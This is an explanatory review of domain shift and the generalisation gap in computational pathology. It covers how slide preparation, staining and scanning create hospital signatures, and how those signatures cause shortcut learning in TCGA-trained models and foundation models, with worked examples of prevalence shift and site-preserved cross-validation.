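# Domain shift and the generalisation gap in computational pathology and microscopy models

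## How slides become images, and what domain shift means

Computational pathology uses software, today mostly neural networks, to analyse tissue images. Its models detect cancer in biopsies, grade tumours, count dividing cells, and estimate genetic changes or a patient's survival from how the tissue looks. Similar models classify microscope images of blood cells, or of cells grown in the laboratory for drug research. Developers train such a model on images labelled with the right answers, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels.

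A model's training examples usually come from a few hospitals or laboratories. The model often does worse on images from elsewhere, even when the disease is the same. The difference between the training data and the new data is called domain shift, and the loss of performance is called the generalisation gap. In their survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023, published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025), Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues trace the problem to differences in scanners, tissue preparation, staining and labelling.

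### From biopsy to image

After a doctor removes a piece of tissue, laboratory staff fix it in formalin to stop it decaying. The wait before fixation and the time in the fixative both vary. *Pre-analytical variables affecting breast cancer biomarker expression* (2026) reports that at one hospital laboratory, biopsies spent 18 to 83 hours in fixative and mastectomy specimens 43 to 147 hours. In a small comparison of 16 samples, *Pre-Analytical Variables in Digestive Cancer Pathology* (2026) found that the detail visible in cell nuclei varied with fixation time.

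Staff then embed the tissue in a block of paraffin wax and cut thin sections from the block. Each laboratory sets its own section thickness, between 2 and 5 µm. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm. One technician cut all the sections on one machine, the slides went through the stainer in a single batch, and one scanner digitised them, so very little apart from thickness differed. Thicker sections came out darker and blurrier, with higher measured contrast. The measured area of the nuclei grew with thickness up to 4 µm. Their mean brightness at 2 µm and at 5 µm differed significantly from that at 3 µm, although all three thicknesses are within normal laboratory practice. The experiment measured only image features, not how often a diagnostic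 model would change its answer.

Some blur comes from the microscope's optics. *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning* (2022) gives the depth of field of a 40× objective as about 1 µm, so part of any thicker section is out of focus.

The next step is staining, since unstained tissue is nearly transparent. The standard dyes are haematoxylin, which colours nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other tissue pink. Together they are called H&E. The result varies between laboratories and from week to week within the same laboratory. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026) lists several reasons: pre-diluted dyes degrade with temperature and storage time, section thickness affects the stain, and pathologists prefer different balances of blue and pink. There is no universally accepted objective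 standard for an adequate H&E stain, and *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* (2024) reports that laboratories had until then had no routine way to measure staining. Staining can vary widely even within a single collection of slides. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) reports haematoxylin intensities from 0.57 to 3.10 in the SurGen collection, a more than fivefold range.

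A scanner then photographs the stained slide in thousands of small fields, and software stitches these into a single digital image of the entire slide, called a whole-slide image. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) reports that most clinical scanners work at 20× or 40× magnification, or roughly 0.5 or 0.25 µm of tissue per pixel. At 40×, a piece of tissue 15 mm square becomes an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 3.6 billion in all. Scanners from different manufacturers differ in optics, colour calibration and file format. A slide scanned at 20× typically takes up 1 to 2 gigabytes, so many laboratories accept lossy compression, which saves space by discarding some of the image information. Laboratories differ in how strongly they compress the files.

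In *Use of quality checks and processes across digital histopathology*, Pye, Brettle and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 European centres in a consortium that is building a shared archive of slides. On average, 77% of the centres had defined, mandatory and documented quality checks for staining, 62% had them for scanning, and 34% had them for computational analysis. The respondents were experienced leaders in digital pathology, so ordinary laboratories may well do less.

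Slides that go through these steps together tend to share the same quirks. The resulting systematic, non-biological variation between groups of slides is called a batch effect. Batch correction adjusts measurements, or a model's internal representation of the images, to remove this variation. *Empiric Methods to Account for Pre-analytical Variability in Digital Histopathology* (2019) used a simple version on brain tissue from people with a form of dementia. The study compared nearly adjacent sections of the same tissue across two staining batches, found a consistent linear relation between the two sets of measurements, and used it to convert one into the other. This method relies on the neighbouring sections being biologically alike. Two hospitals with different patients don't have such matched sections, so it is much harder to separate staining differences from biological ones.

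### From image to prediction

A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into small squares called tiles, often 224 pixels on a side. At 20×, a tile that size covers a square of tissue about 0.11 mm wide, and the 15 mm piece of tissue above yields more than 17,000 tiles.

Most current systems pass the tiles to a foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images and reused for many tasks. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains how a network can learn without labels, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of an image or by producing matching outputs for two altered copies of the same image. This lets developers use far more images than pathologists could annotate. UNI, a widely used pathology model, learned from about 100,000 whole-slide images, and Virchow from 1.5 million.

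The foundation model turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Tiles that share features the network has learned to detect get similar embeddings. To find out what information an embedding contains, researchers train a simple classifier on it, called a probe, which usually just computes a weighted sum of the numbers. If a probe can separate tumour from normal tissue, the embedding holds that information in an easily accessible form. Probes can also detect unwanted information, such as which hospital a tile came from.

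A diagnosis normally belongs to the whole slide, and nobody has marked which tiles justify it. So a second, small network has to combine the tile embeddings. In the common attention-based design it assigns each tile k a weight aₖ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and forms a weighted average of the embeddings hₖ:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

A final layer turns z into a prediction for the slide. The network learns the weights from the slide labels alone, and ideally gives high weight to the tiles that contain the lesion. *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology* (2025) treats this design as the standard way to compare pathology encoders, because clinical labels exist for slides and rarely for tiles. Probes on tiles take much less compute. *From Patches to Patients* (2026) compared 19 foundation models on 16 tile-level and 42 slide-level tasks and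 found that tile-level and slide-level performance were correlated highly enough to use tile-level results to shortlist encoders. It still recommends slide-level tests before clinical use.

Developers usually keep the foundation model frozen and train only the small network on top, because a huge encoder would overfit on a few hundred labelled slides and training the whole chain from tile to slide takes a lot of memory. This matters for domain shift because training the small network cannot alter the encoder's embeddings, so any traces of scanner or stain in them remain. The small network can use those traces if they happen to predict the label in the training data (shortcut learning).

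### Four kinds of shift

Jahanifar and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of image X and label Y in data from a given source, such as one hospital or one scanner. Domain shift means that this distribution differs between the source domain s, which supplied the training data, and the target domain t, where people want to use the model: Pₛ(X,Y) ≠ Pₜ(X,Y).

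A joint distribution can be split into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(Y) is the proportion of each class, and P(X|Y) describes what images of a given class look like. P(X) is the distribution of images regardless of class, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given image. A shift in any of the four has its own name.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X), in the simplest case with P(Y|X) unchanged. The standard example is a set of slides that a laboratory scans on two machines, producing images with different colours but the same diagnoses. A model trained on images from one scanner can fail on images from the other because it only approximates P(Y|X) in the region where it had training data, and nothing guarantees its behaviour outside that region.

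**Prior shift** is a change in P(Y), the proportions of the labels. Developers often train a detector of mitoses (dividing cells) on tiles chosen because they contain many of them, but most of an ordinary whole-slide image contains none.

**Posterior shift** is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same image would get a different label. Two pathologists may disagree on whether a dark, irregular nucleus is dividing, and a model trained on one pathologist's labels will then look wrong when judged against the other's. Posterior shift can also occur when nobody labels the images by eye. If two hospitals treat the same cancer differently, patients with identical slides will survive for different lengths of time, so the relationship a model uses to predict survival from slides will differ between the hospitals.

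**Class-conditional shift** is a change in P(X|Y) for some class. Tumour cells from late-stage patients can look different from early-stage ones while the connective tissue around them looks the same.

Names for the types of shift vary between papers. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, calls prior shift "label shift" and posterior shift "concept shift".

The four factors are mathematically linked, so the kinds of shift overlap even in their definitions. Suppose the class proportions P(Y) change while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays fixed. P(X) is the sum of P(X|y)P(y) over all classes y, so it changes as well; a clinic with more tumours produces more images of tumours. P(Y|X), which equals P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X) by Bayes' rule, also changes, because an ambiguous cell is more likely to be malignant where most patients have cancer. A pure prior shift therefore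 also meets the formal definitions of covariate and posterior shift. It is distinguished by the fixed appearance of each class, and any correction method depends on that.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) refines the scheme by adding a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image X measures imperfectly. A nucleus can be darker in one hospital's images because the section was thicker, or because the tumours there are biologically different. Both change P(X|Y), but Castro and colleagues call the first an acquisition shift (a change in P(X|Z)) and the second a manifestation shift (a change in P(Z|Y)). Better image processing may correct the acquisition shift but not the manifestation shift, which they think is impossible to correct without strong assumptions about how the disease differs. They are equally pessimistic about changes in labelling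 practice, which may require relabelling part of the data.

### Sensitivity, AUC and a change of prevalence

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and users choose a threshold above which a case counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that score below it. Raising the threshold typically lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, while lowering it does the reverse.

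The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if every score drops by 0.3, even though a threshold of 0.5 might then miss most of the cancers.

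F1 depends on the threshold. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of positive calls that are correct. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model assigns cases a 20% chance of cancer, about 20% of those cases have it. A model may rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out.

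Prior shift affects these measures differently. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 30% of the cases in the development data are positive. Among 10,000 such cases, it correctly flags 2,700 of the 3,000 positives and wrongly flags 350 of the 7,000 negatives, so about 89% of its 3,050 positive calls are correct.

If a screening clinic uses the same model on a population in which 2% have the disease, and images of each class look exactly as before, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 10,000 cases, the model flags 180 of the 200 positives and 490 of the 9,800 negatives. Only 180 of its 670 positive calls are correct, about 27%.

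| | 30% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 2,700 | 180 |
| False positives | 350 | 490 |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 89% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 95% | 90% and 95% |

The AUC would not change either, but F1 would fall by more than half. This counts against the advice of Jahanifar and colleagues, who recommend F1 under prior shift because they consider it resistant to such changes. F1 does have one advantage over plain accuracy, since a model that labels everything negative gets an F1 of zero. But F1 values from two hospitals with different prevalence are not comparable.

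The predicted probabilities also become wrong, but they can be corrected if the new prevalence is known and the appearance of each class has stayed the same. Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The correction multiplies the model's odds by the odds of disease in the new population and divides the result by the odds of disease in the old one. In the example, this factor is (0.02/0.98) / (0.30/0.70), or 1/21. If a calibrated model gave a case a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1, the corrected odds are 9 to 21, or a probability of 30%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that uncorrected shifts in prevalence led to poor calibration, poor choices of threshold and misleading performance scores.

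### One classifier at a second hospital

In practice, class proportions rarely change alone. A new hospital may also differ in its scanner, staining, patients and pathologists' habits. It may also have used some rule to select the slides it contributed to a study, which further changes the distribution.

Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) document one case in detail in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They used the standard pipeline, with four frozen foundation models and an attention network on top. They trained it on BRACS, a public set of 547 breast slides from 189 patients, all from one maker's scanners, to classify slides as benign, atypical (abnormal growth that may call for surgery) or malignant. They then applied the models unchanged to 118 slides from a hospital in Granada that used another make of scanner.

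At the new hospital, the model became useless for sorting out harmless slides, although its AUC, averaged over the three classes, fell only slightly. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 in BRACS, depending on the foundation model, and 0.82 to 0.86 at the new hospital. The researchers had also fixed a threshold in BRACS that caught at least 94% of atypical and malignant slides. That threshold correctly cleared about half of the benign slides in BRACS, but between none and 7% at the new hospital, because the scores of benign slides had moved towards those of lesions. The averaged AUC fell so little partly because malignant slides were still easy to rank above the rest.

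To test for a prior shift, Hernandez and colleagues reweighted BRACS to match the new hospital's mix of cases. After reweighting, the expected AUC for benign against atypical slides was 0.77 to 0.83, but the observed AUC was 0.45 to 0.60, which is close to chance. They then trained a classifier to tell which of the two sources a single tile came from, a common test for covariate shift. Its AUC was 1.00, even on tiles of fat, which has no bearing on the diagnosis. Differences in how the images were produced are therefore the most likely cause of the poor performance. The new hospital had only 15 atypical slides, but specificity also fell in a second, larger outside collection, from 0.50 to 0.22.

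The same data also contain a class-conditional shift, which worked in the opposite direction. Each BRACS slide is labelled with its most severe lesion, and 69% of the slides labelled ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) also contained atypical lesions. The Granada pathologist had picked slides that each contained only one kind of lesion. This made it easier to tell atypical ductal hyperplasia, the most common atypical lesion in the data, from carcinoma in situ at the new hospital, where the AUC was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 in BRACS. Posterior shift is also hard to rule out. Hernandez and colleagues cite a comparison of 36 Dutch laboratories in which pathologists graded between 30% and 73% of carcinomas in situ as high, depending on the laboratory.

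Mixtures like this are a practical problem because each kind of shift needs a different remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that methods which work against a change of scanner fail when prevalence has changed, and proposes software to identify whether the scanner, the prevalence or both have changed. The odds correction fails when the scanner has changed, because it assumes that images of each class look the same as before.

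### The generalisation gap and how to test for it

The generalisation gap is a model's performance on new cases from the source domain minus its performance on cases from the target domain. In much of machine learning, the term instead means the difference between performance on the training examples and on held-out examples from the same source. That difference measures overfitting, the extent to which a model has memorised its examples. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.99 on its training slides, 0.95 on other patients from the same hospital and 0.85 at a second hospital. Overfitting accounts for 0.04, and the generalisation gap is 0.10. Training on more patients from the first hospital would reduce overfitting but might not narrow the gap.

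Even if the model is not at fault, a positive gap may arise because the new cases are harder or their labels less reliable. The gap can also be negative, as with the carcinomas in situ in Granada. To attribute a gap to scanners or stains, researchers have to hold the cases constant, ideally by imaging the same slides twice, or at least adjust for differences between the patient groups.

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If done carefully, it detects overfitting. All of a patient's tiles and slides must go on the same side of the split, or the model can score well by recognising the patient. Castro and colleagues add that developers who repeatedly use the same test set let information from it influence their choices, which eventually makes the results too optimistic. Even flawless internal validation cannot detect a generalisation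 gap, because the held-out slides share the same scanner, stain and pathologists as the training slides.

External validation tests a model on data from a source that contributed nothing to training or tuning. It can reveal only the shifts present at the participating sites, and Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues (2026) stress in *The accuracy–utility gap* that it does not remove them. A hospital that finds a shift can then recalibrate the model, adapt it, or restrict where staff may use it.

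Researchers use two broad strategies to reduce the gap. Domain adaptation fits the model to the target domain using some data from it, with or without labels. Domain generalisation aims to produce a model that works in domains it has no data from, for example by using special training algorithms or varying the colours of the training images. Adaptation is the easier problem, but it requires new data and repeated work at each new hospital. It can also fall short. When Hernandez and colleagues reset the threshold with 100 slides from the Granada hospital, specificity did not return to its level in BRACS. A new threshold only moves the cut-off along the model's ranking of slides, and that ranking no longer reliably separated benign from atypical slides.

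## Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Developers who have no slides from a second hospital often train and test a model on different parts of one public collection. In cancer research, that collection is often The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which holds more than 20,000 digital slides along with the patients' genetic and clinical data. A team can use it to train a model that predicts mutations, gene activity or survival from slides, without collecting any tissue. For rare cancers, there may be no second dataset to test on. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues noted in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021) that several groups had built models on TCGA with little or no external validation, and showed how misleading the reported accuracy could be.

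### Where the slides came from

TCGA's tissue came from more than 140 hospitals, laboratories and biobanks. Each sample's name contains a two-character code that stands for one institution and one cancer type. Code 02, for example, means glioblastoma (a brain tumour) from the MD Anderson cancer centre. An institution that supplied tissue from several cancer types has several codes.

In *Biased data, biased AI* (2023), Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues counted 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, supplied by 141 institutions. Just 24 institutions supplied more than 74% of the slides, and 57 supplied slides of only one cancer type. A model that recognises one of those 57 institutions can give the right cancer type without using any information about the cells.

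Other labels also vary by submitting site. Howard and colleagues compared sites across six cancers and more than 3,000 patients. In breast cancer, sites differed significantly in patients' age, ancestry and body weight, hormone receptor status, TP53 gene mutations, and the proportion of patients whose disease had progressed within three years. Only two sites had progression within that time in most of their breast cancer patients, and the University of Chicago was the only site where most of these patients had African ancestry. Tumour stage varied between sites in all six cancers.

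### Recognising a hospital from its slides

Howard and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the submitting site from image tiles. Its average AUC for telling one site from the rest ranged from 0.964 in squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical data averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the first network's performance. Stain normalisation, which recolours images to a common standard, weakened the signal but did not remove it. Even after conversion to greyscale, the average AUC stayed above 0.85 in every cancer.

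The researchers built an artificial "site" from a single hospital's breast slides to separate the effects of biology and staining. They marked 23 of 69 slides as the target group and trained models to pick them out. In some runs they raised the share of target tumours that lacked oestrogen receptors, a biological difference visible in the tissue. In others they shifted the colours of the target slides by up to 5%. With all 23 slides recoloured, the models reached an AUC of 1.00, and greyscale normalisation lowered it only to 0.934. When many of the slides were recoloured, the biological difference no longer consistently improved recognition.

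This suggests that staining is a major part of the signature, but the simulation left out scanning and image compression. How much scanners contribute is hard to establish. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes TCGA's digitisation as centralised, while *Self-identified African ancestry and pathomics-derived tumor-infiltrating lymphocyte scores* describes a mix of scanning protocols from multiple institutions. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) report finding no systematic scanner records that could resolve this.

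A network can pick up the signature without being trained to recognise hospitals. Dehkharghanian and colleagues fitted a small classifier to the outputs of DenseNet, a network trained on everyday photographs. The classifier identified the right institution for 70% of slides from the 24 largest contributors. Accuracy rose to 86% with KimiaNet, which has the same architecture but was trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides. KimiaNet also did better within each single cancer type, so its ability to distinguish cancer types cannot fully explain the improvement. It had probably learned features of the institutions because they helped it predict the cancer type.

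The signature also distorted image search, which finds earlier cases that resemble a new slide. Ten of the 40 prostate slides in one test came from the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers retrieved the five most similar slides for each of the ten, and 43 of the 50 results were also from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) could tell which of five TCGA lung cancer sites an image came from with over 90% accuracy, using embeddings from any of most of the foundation models they tested. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached 96% to 99.7% accuracy on three of those sites with six newer models.

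### How a model learns a shortcut

Being able to recognise the hospital from an image is a problem only when the hospital also predicts the label, because training rewards any feature that reduces errors, whether or not it relates to disease. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such shortcut learning from other fields: rulers in photographs of skin lesions and radiographic markers in X-ray images.

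Suppose hospitals A and B each send 1,000 slides. At A, 900 show a tumour and 100 show normal tissue, while at B the numbers are reversed. Slides from A are slightly bluer. The colour is visible in every tile, whereas a tumour may fill only a few, so the colour is easier to learn. A model that labels every bluer slide a tumour and every other slide normal classifies 900 slides from each hospital correctly, an accuracy of 90%.

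If the developers hold out a random fifth of the slides for testing, the held-out slides contain the same mixture, and the model again scores about 90%. The error shows only when the link between hospital and label changes:

| Data the model meets | Tumours among 1,000 slides from A | Tumours among 1,000 slides from B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| No link | 500 | 500 | 50% |
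| Reversed link | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Real models can combine the signature with evidence from the tissue. Suppose the tissue has a visible sign that correctly identifies 80% of tumours and 80% of normal slides at both hospitals. The sign changes the odds of a tumour by a factor of 4 (80/20), but the hospital changes them by a factor of 9 (90/10), so following the hospital when the two disagree gives fewer errors on the training data. The most accurate model for that data therefore ignores the sign. It scores 50% where the link between hospital and diagnosis is absent, even though the sign alone would have scored 80%. If the sign were right 95% of the time, its factor would be 19 (95/5) and it would outweigh the hospital. Shortcuts should therefore reduce accuracy most for labels that are hard to see in the tissue.

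Zhang and colleagues tested the reversed case on TCGA slides of squamous cell lung cancer. They trained classifiers on foundation-model embeddings to separate tumour from normal tiles. In the most extreme training set, all the normal tiles came from one group of sites and all the tumour tiles from another, and the test set reversed this arrangement. Every standard pathology foundation model they tested had an AUC of 0.5 or lower. Only their own system scored above 0.5. It uses a general-purpose language model to write a description of the tissue and a second model to turn that text into an embedding.

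### Keeping each site on one side of the split

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the patients at random into equal groups, called folds. They train on all folds but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Site-preserved cross-validation keeps all patients from one site in the same fold. With the two hospitals above, the model would train on A alone, where every slide has the same signature, so the signature could not help it tell tumour from normal tissue.

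This rule can leave the folds lopsided, for instance with most of the tumours in one of them. Howard and colleagues therefore searched for the assignment of sites to folds that minimises

Error = Σ over labels f and folds c of [ Σ over sites s of m(s,c) × n(s,f) − N(f)/k ]²

Here n(s,f) is the number of patients with label f at site s, and m(s,c) is 1 if site s is in fold c and 0 otherwise. N(f) is the total number of patients with label f, and k is the number of folds. The error is zero when every fold has an equal share of every label. For 32 of 58 labels, these folds were as well balanced as ordinary folds.

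They then trained models for all 58 labels with both kinds of cross-validation. Keeping sites together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by 0.291 at most. Ordinary cross-validation had suggested that 56 of the labels were predictable, but 20 of these no longer were. The results for individual labels differed widely:

| Label and cancer | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, site-preserved folds |
|---|---|---|
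| Ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous cell lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year progression, squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The AUC fell much less for labels with a clear basis in the tissue. It changed little or not at all for the two main types of breast cancer, for hormone receptor status, and for tumour grade in kidney and in head and neck cancer. Several mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer, also remained predictable. Some of the other genetic changes were rare, and Howard and colleagues warn that chance may explain part of the declines for those changes.

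Without stain normalisation, 36% of the predictable labels could no longer be predicted when each site's slides were kept together in either the training or the test set. With normalisation or random colour changes during training, the figure fell to between 18% and 27%.

Of the 20 breast cancer patients from the University of Chicago, 17 had African ancestry and 3 had European ancestry. Models trained with ordinary cross-validation wrongly predicted African ancestry significantly more often than models trained without that hospital's slides. Women with African ancestry have a poorer breast cancer prognosis, partly because of delayed or inadequate treatment. A survival model that infers ancestry from a hospital's stain could reproduce that inequality in its predictions.

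Losses were smaller in more recent comparisons on easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested tumour detection on TCGA lung sites absent from training. The foundation model Virchow2 had an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.897 when the training data included slides from all sites. For H-optimus-1, the AUC was 0.881 instead of 0.911. The test used only 30 slides.

Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection*, found a similar pattern in gene activity measurements from 10,469 TCGA tumours. Their model classified each tumour as one of 33 cancer types. Keeping tumours with the same site code in one fold lowered mean recall (sensitivity) across cancer types by only 0.010 to 0.027, depending on which codes shared a fold. Most of the loss came from colon and rectal cancer, which are biologically very similar. Recall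 for rectal cancer fell from 0.68 to 0.33.

### Limits of site-preserved testing

The method fails when a label occurs at only one site. All the acute myeloid leukaemias in Chowdhury and Kamal's data came from a single site. Whenever that site was in the test fold, the model had no examples of the disease to learn from, and recall fell from 1.00 to 0. This drop doesn't show whether the original model relied on a shortcut. Howard and colleagues add that the method can hide a real biological association that is present at only one site.

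A milder form of the problem arises when a few sites supply much of the data. One organisation supplied most of the colorectal samples with a known result for microsatellite instability (a DNA repair defect that affects treatment), so one fold contained more than three quarters of the patients. In Chowdhury and Kamal's data, one site code accounted for 44% of the rectal tumours, so part of the drop in recall may come from having fewer rectal tumours to train on.

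Splitting by site code can also leave the same institution in both the training and test data, because one institution can have several codes. Parreño Centeno and colleagues found that 510 TCGA codes corresponded to only 166 recorded institution names. In one of their test sets, only one of the 92 codes also occurred in the training data, but all 54 institutions behind those codes did. This mainly affects models that cover several cancers, and it can make results look worse or better than they should. If a hospital's colon cancers are in the training data and its rectal cancers, under another code, are in the test data, the hospital's signature can lead the model to classify the rectal cancers as colon cancers. Some of the confusion between colon and rectal cancer in Chowdhury and Kamal's experiment may have arisen this way.

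Even a correct split tests the model only on other parts of TCGA. The project required samples with at least 80% tumour nuclei, for example, a threshold that a hospital's routine slides may not meet. Howard and colleagues still regard a separate dataset as the gold standard, and recommend site-preserved folds for early work or when no such dataset is available. Benchmark developers have also adopted these folds. *A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* (2025) used five of them to test mutation prediction on TCGA.

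Site-preserved cross-validation gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy but does not stop a model from learning hospital signatures. The model can still learn them if the training folds contain several hospitals with different proportions of tumours, and testing on the held-out hospital only shows the resulting loss of accuracy. Preventing this requires changing the training itself. Dehkharghanian and colleagues describe one attempt, in which they trained a network to match similar images but never gave it a match from the same hospital. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the institution from the network's outputs fell from 73% to 41% for lung slides and from 68% to 43% for brain slides.

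## Twenty foundation models tested for hospital bias

Foundation models looked like a way to avoid the problems that researchers had found in TCGA. Slides from a few hospitals don't cover most scanners and stains, but a pretraining set of a million slides probably includes many of them. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, pathology encoders are therefore expected to tolerate new stains and scanners better than networks trained on everyday photographs, although the paper notes that their performance still varies between sites.

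A large collection of slides can still come from very few laboratories. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that most leading models were trained on the private archives of one institution or a few health systems. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) report that Virchow2's 3.1 million slides came from a single New York cancer centre, and UNI2-h's 350,000 or more from a single Boston hospital group.

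The training method is another obstacle, because self-supervised learning doesn't tell a network which differences between images are irrelevant. A network trained to fill in hidden parts of a tile has to get the colours right, so it has to register the stain. One trained to produce matching outputs for two altered copies of a tile can use anything the copies share, including features specific to their slide. Developers randomly change the colours of the copies to weaken that clue, but traces of the scanner's optics or the file compression may survive.

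### Ten models and the tiles they confuse

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten public models on tiles from TCGA. They chose five cancer types and five institutions so that each institution had supplied slides of at least three of the cancers, which gave 20 combinations of institution and cancer. They took ten tiles from each of ten slides per combination, 2,000 tiles in all.

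A simple probe on the embeddings identified the correct institution for 93% to 99% of tiles, depending on the model, but the correct cancer type for only 69% to 83%. Some tiles probably show too little to reveal which organ they came from, which limits accuracy on cancer type. The three models that were best at recognising cancer type (Phikon, Phikon-v2 and EXAONEPath) were also the best at recognising the institution, so De Jong and colleagues question whether these models' accuracy would carry over to new hospitals.

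The researchers then examined individual mistakes using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common class among the tiles with the most similar embeddings. Each mistake can therefore be traced to the neighbours that caused it. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five institutions had supplied data. If the embeddings ignored the institution, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same institution as the misclassified tile. The share was higher than that for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest misleading neighbours.

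A trained classifier might learn to ignore the parts of an embedding that identify the hospital. To check this, de Jong and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour mistakes with those of a logistic regression. The logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify tiles that the nearest-neighbour method often got wrong because of their institution. This is weaker evidence, since a tile with little recognisable tissue would be hard for both methods.

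They summarised each model in a single number, which they called the robustness index. For every tile they took the 50 nearest neighbours, counted those of the same cancer type and those from the same institution, and divided the first total by the second:

R = (neighbours of the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same institution)

Virchow2 scored 1.20 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A score of 1 is a modest standard because random embeddings would also score about 1 on this dataset, where the tiles fall into groups of 500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 both by institution and by cancer type.

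### The PathoROB benchmark

De Jong and Teuwen then worked with a Berlin group on a larger test. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and used it to evaluate 20 foundation models. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. PathoROB has about 100,000 tiles in four datasets. Camelyon contains lymph nodes with and without breast cancer metastases, two datasets are different selections from TCGA, and the fourth covers tissue from patients with oesophageal cancer. The researchers balanced the datasets so that knowing the hospital does not help in guessing the class.

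The benchmark has three metrics. A new version of the robustness index describes which embeddings lie close together. The average performance drop measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. A clustering score measures whether an algorithm without access to labels groups embeddings by tissue or by hospital.

Such clustering can fail badly. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles and compared the clusters with the tiles' hospital and cancer labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for the presence of cancer.

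All 20 models had robustness deficits. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the study, the hospital of origin could be recovered from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. This example shows that a hospital's signature can override obvious signs of cancer, but not how often such errors occur in practice.

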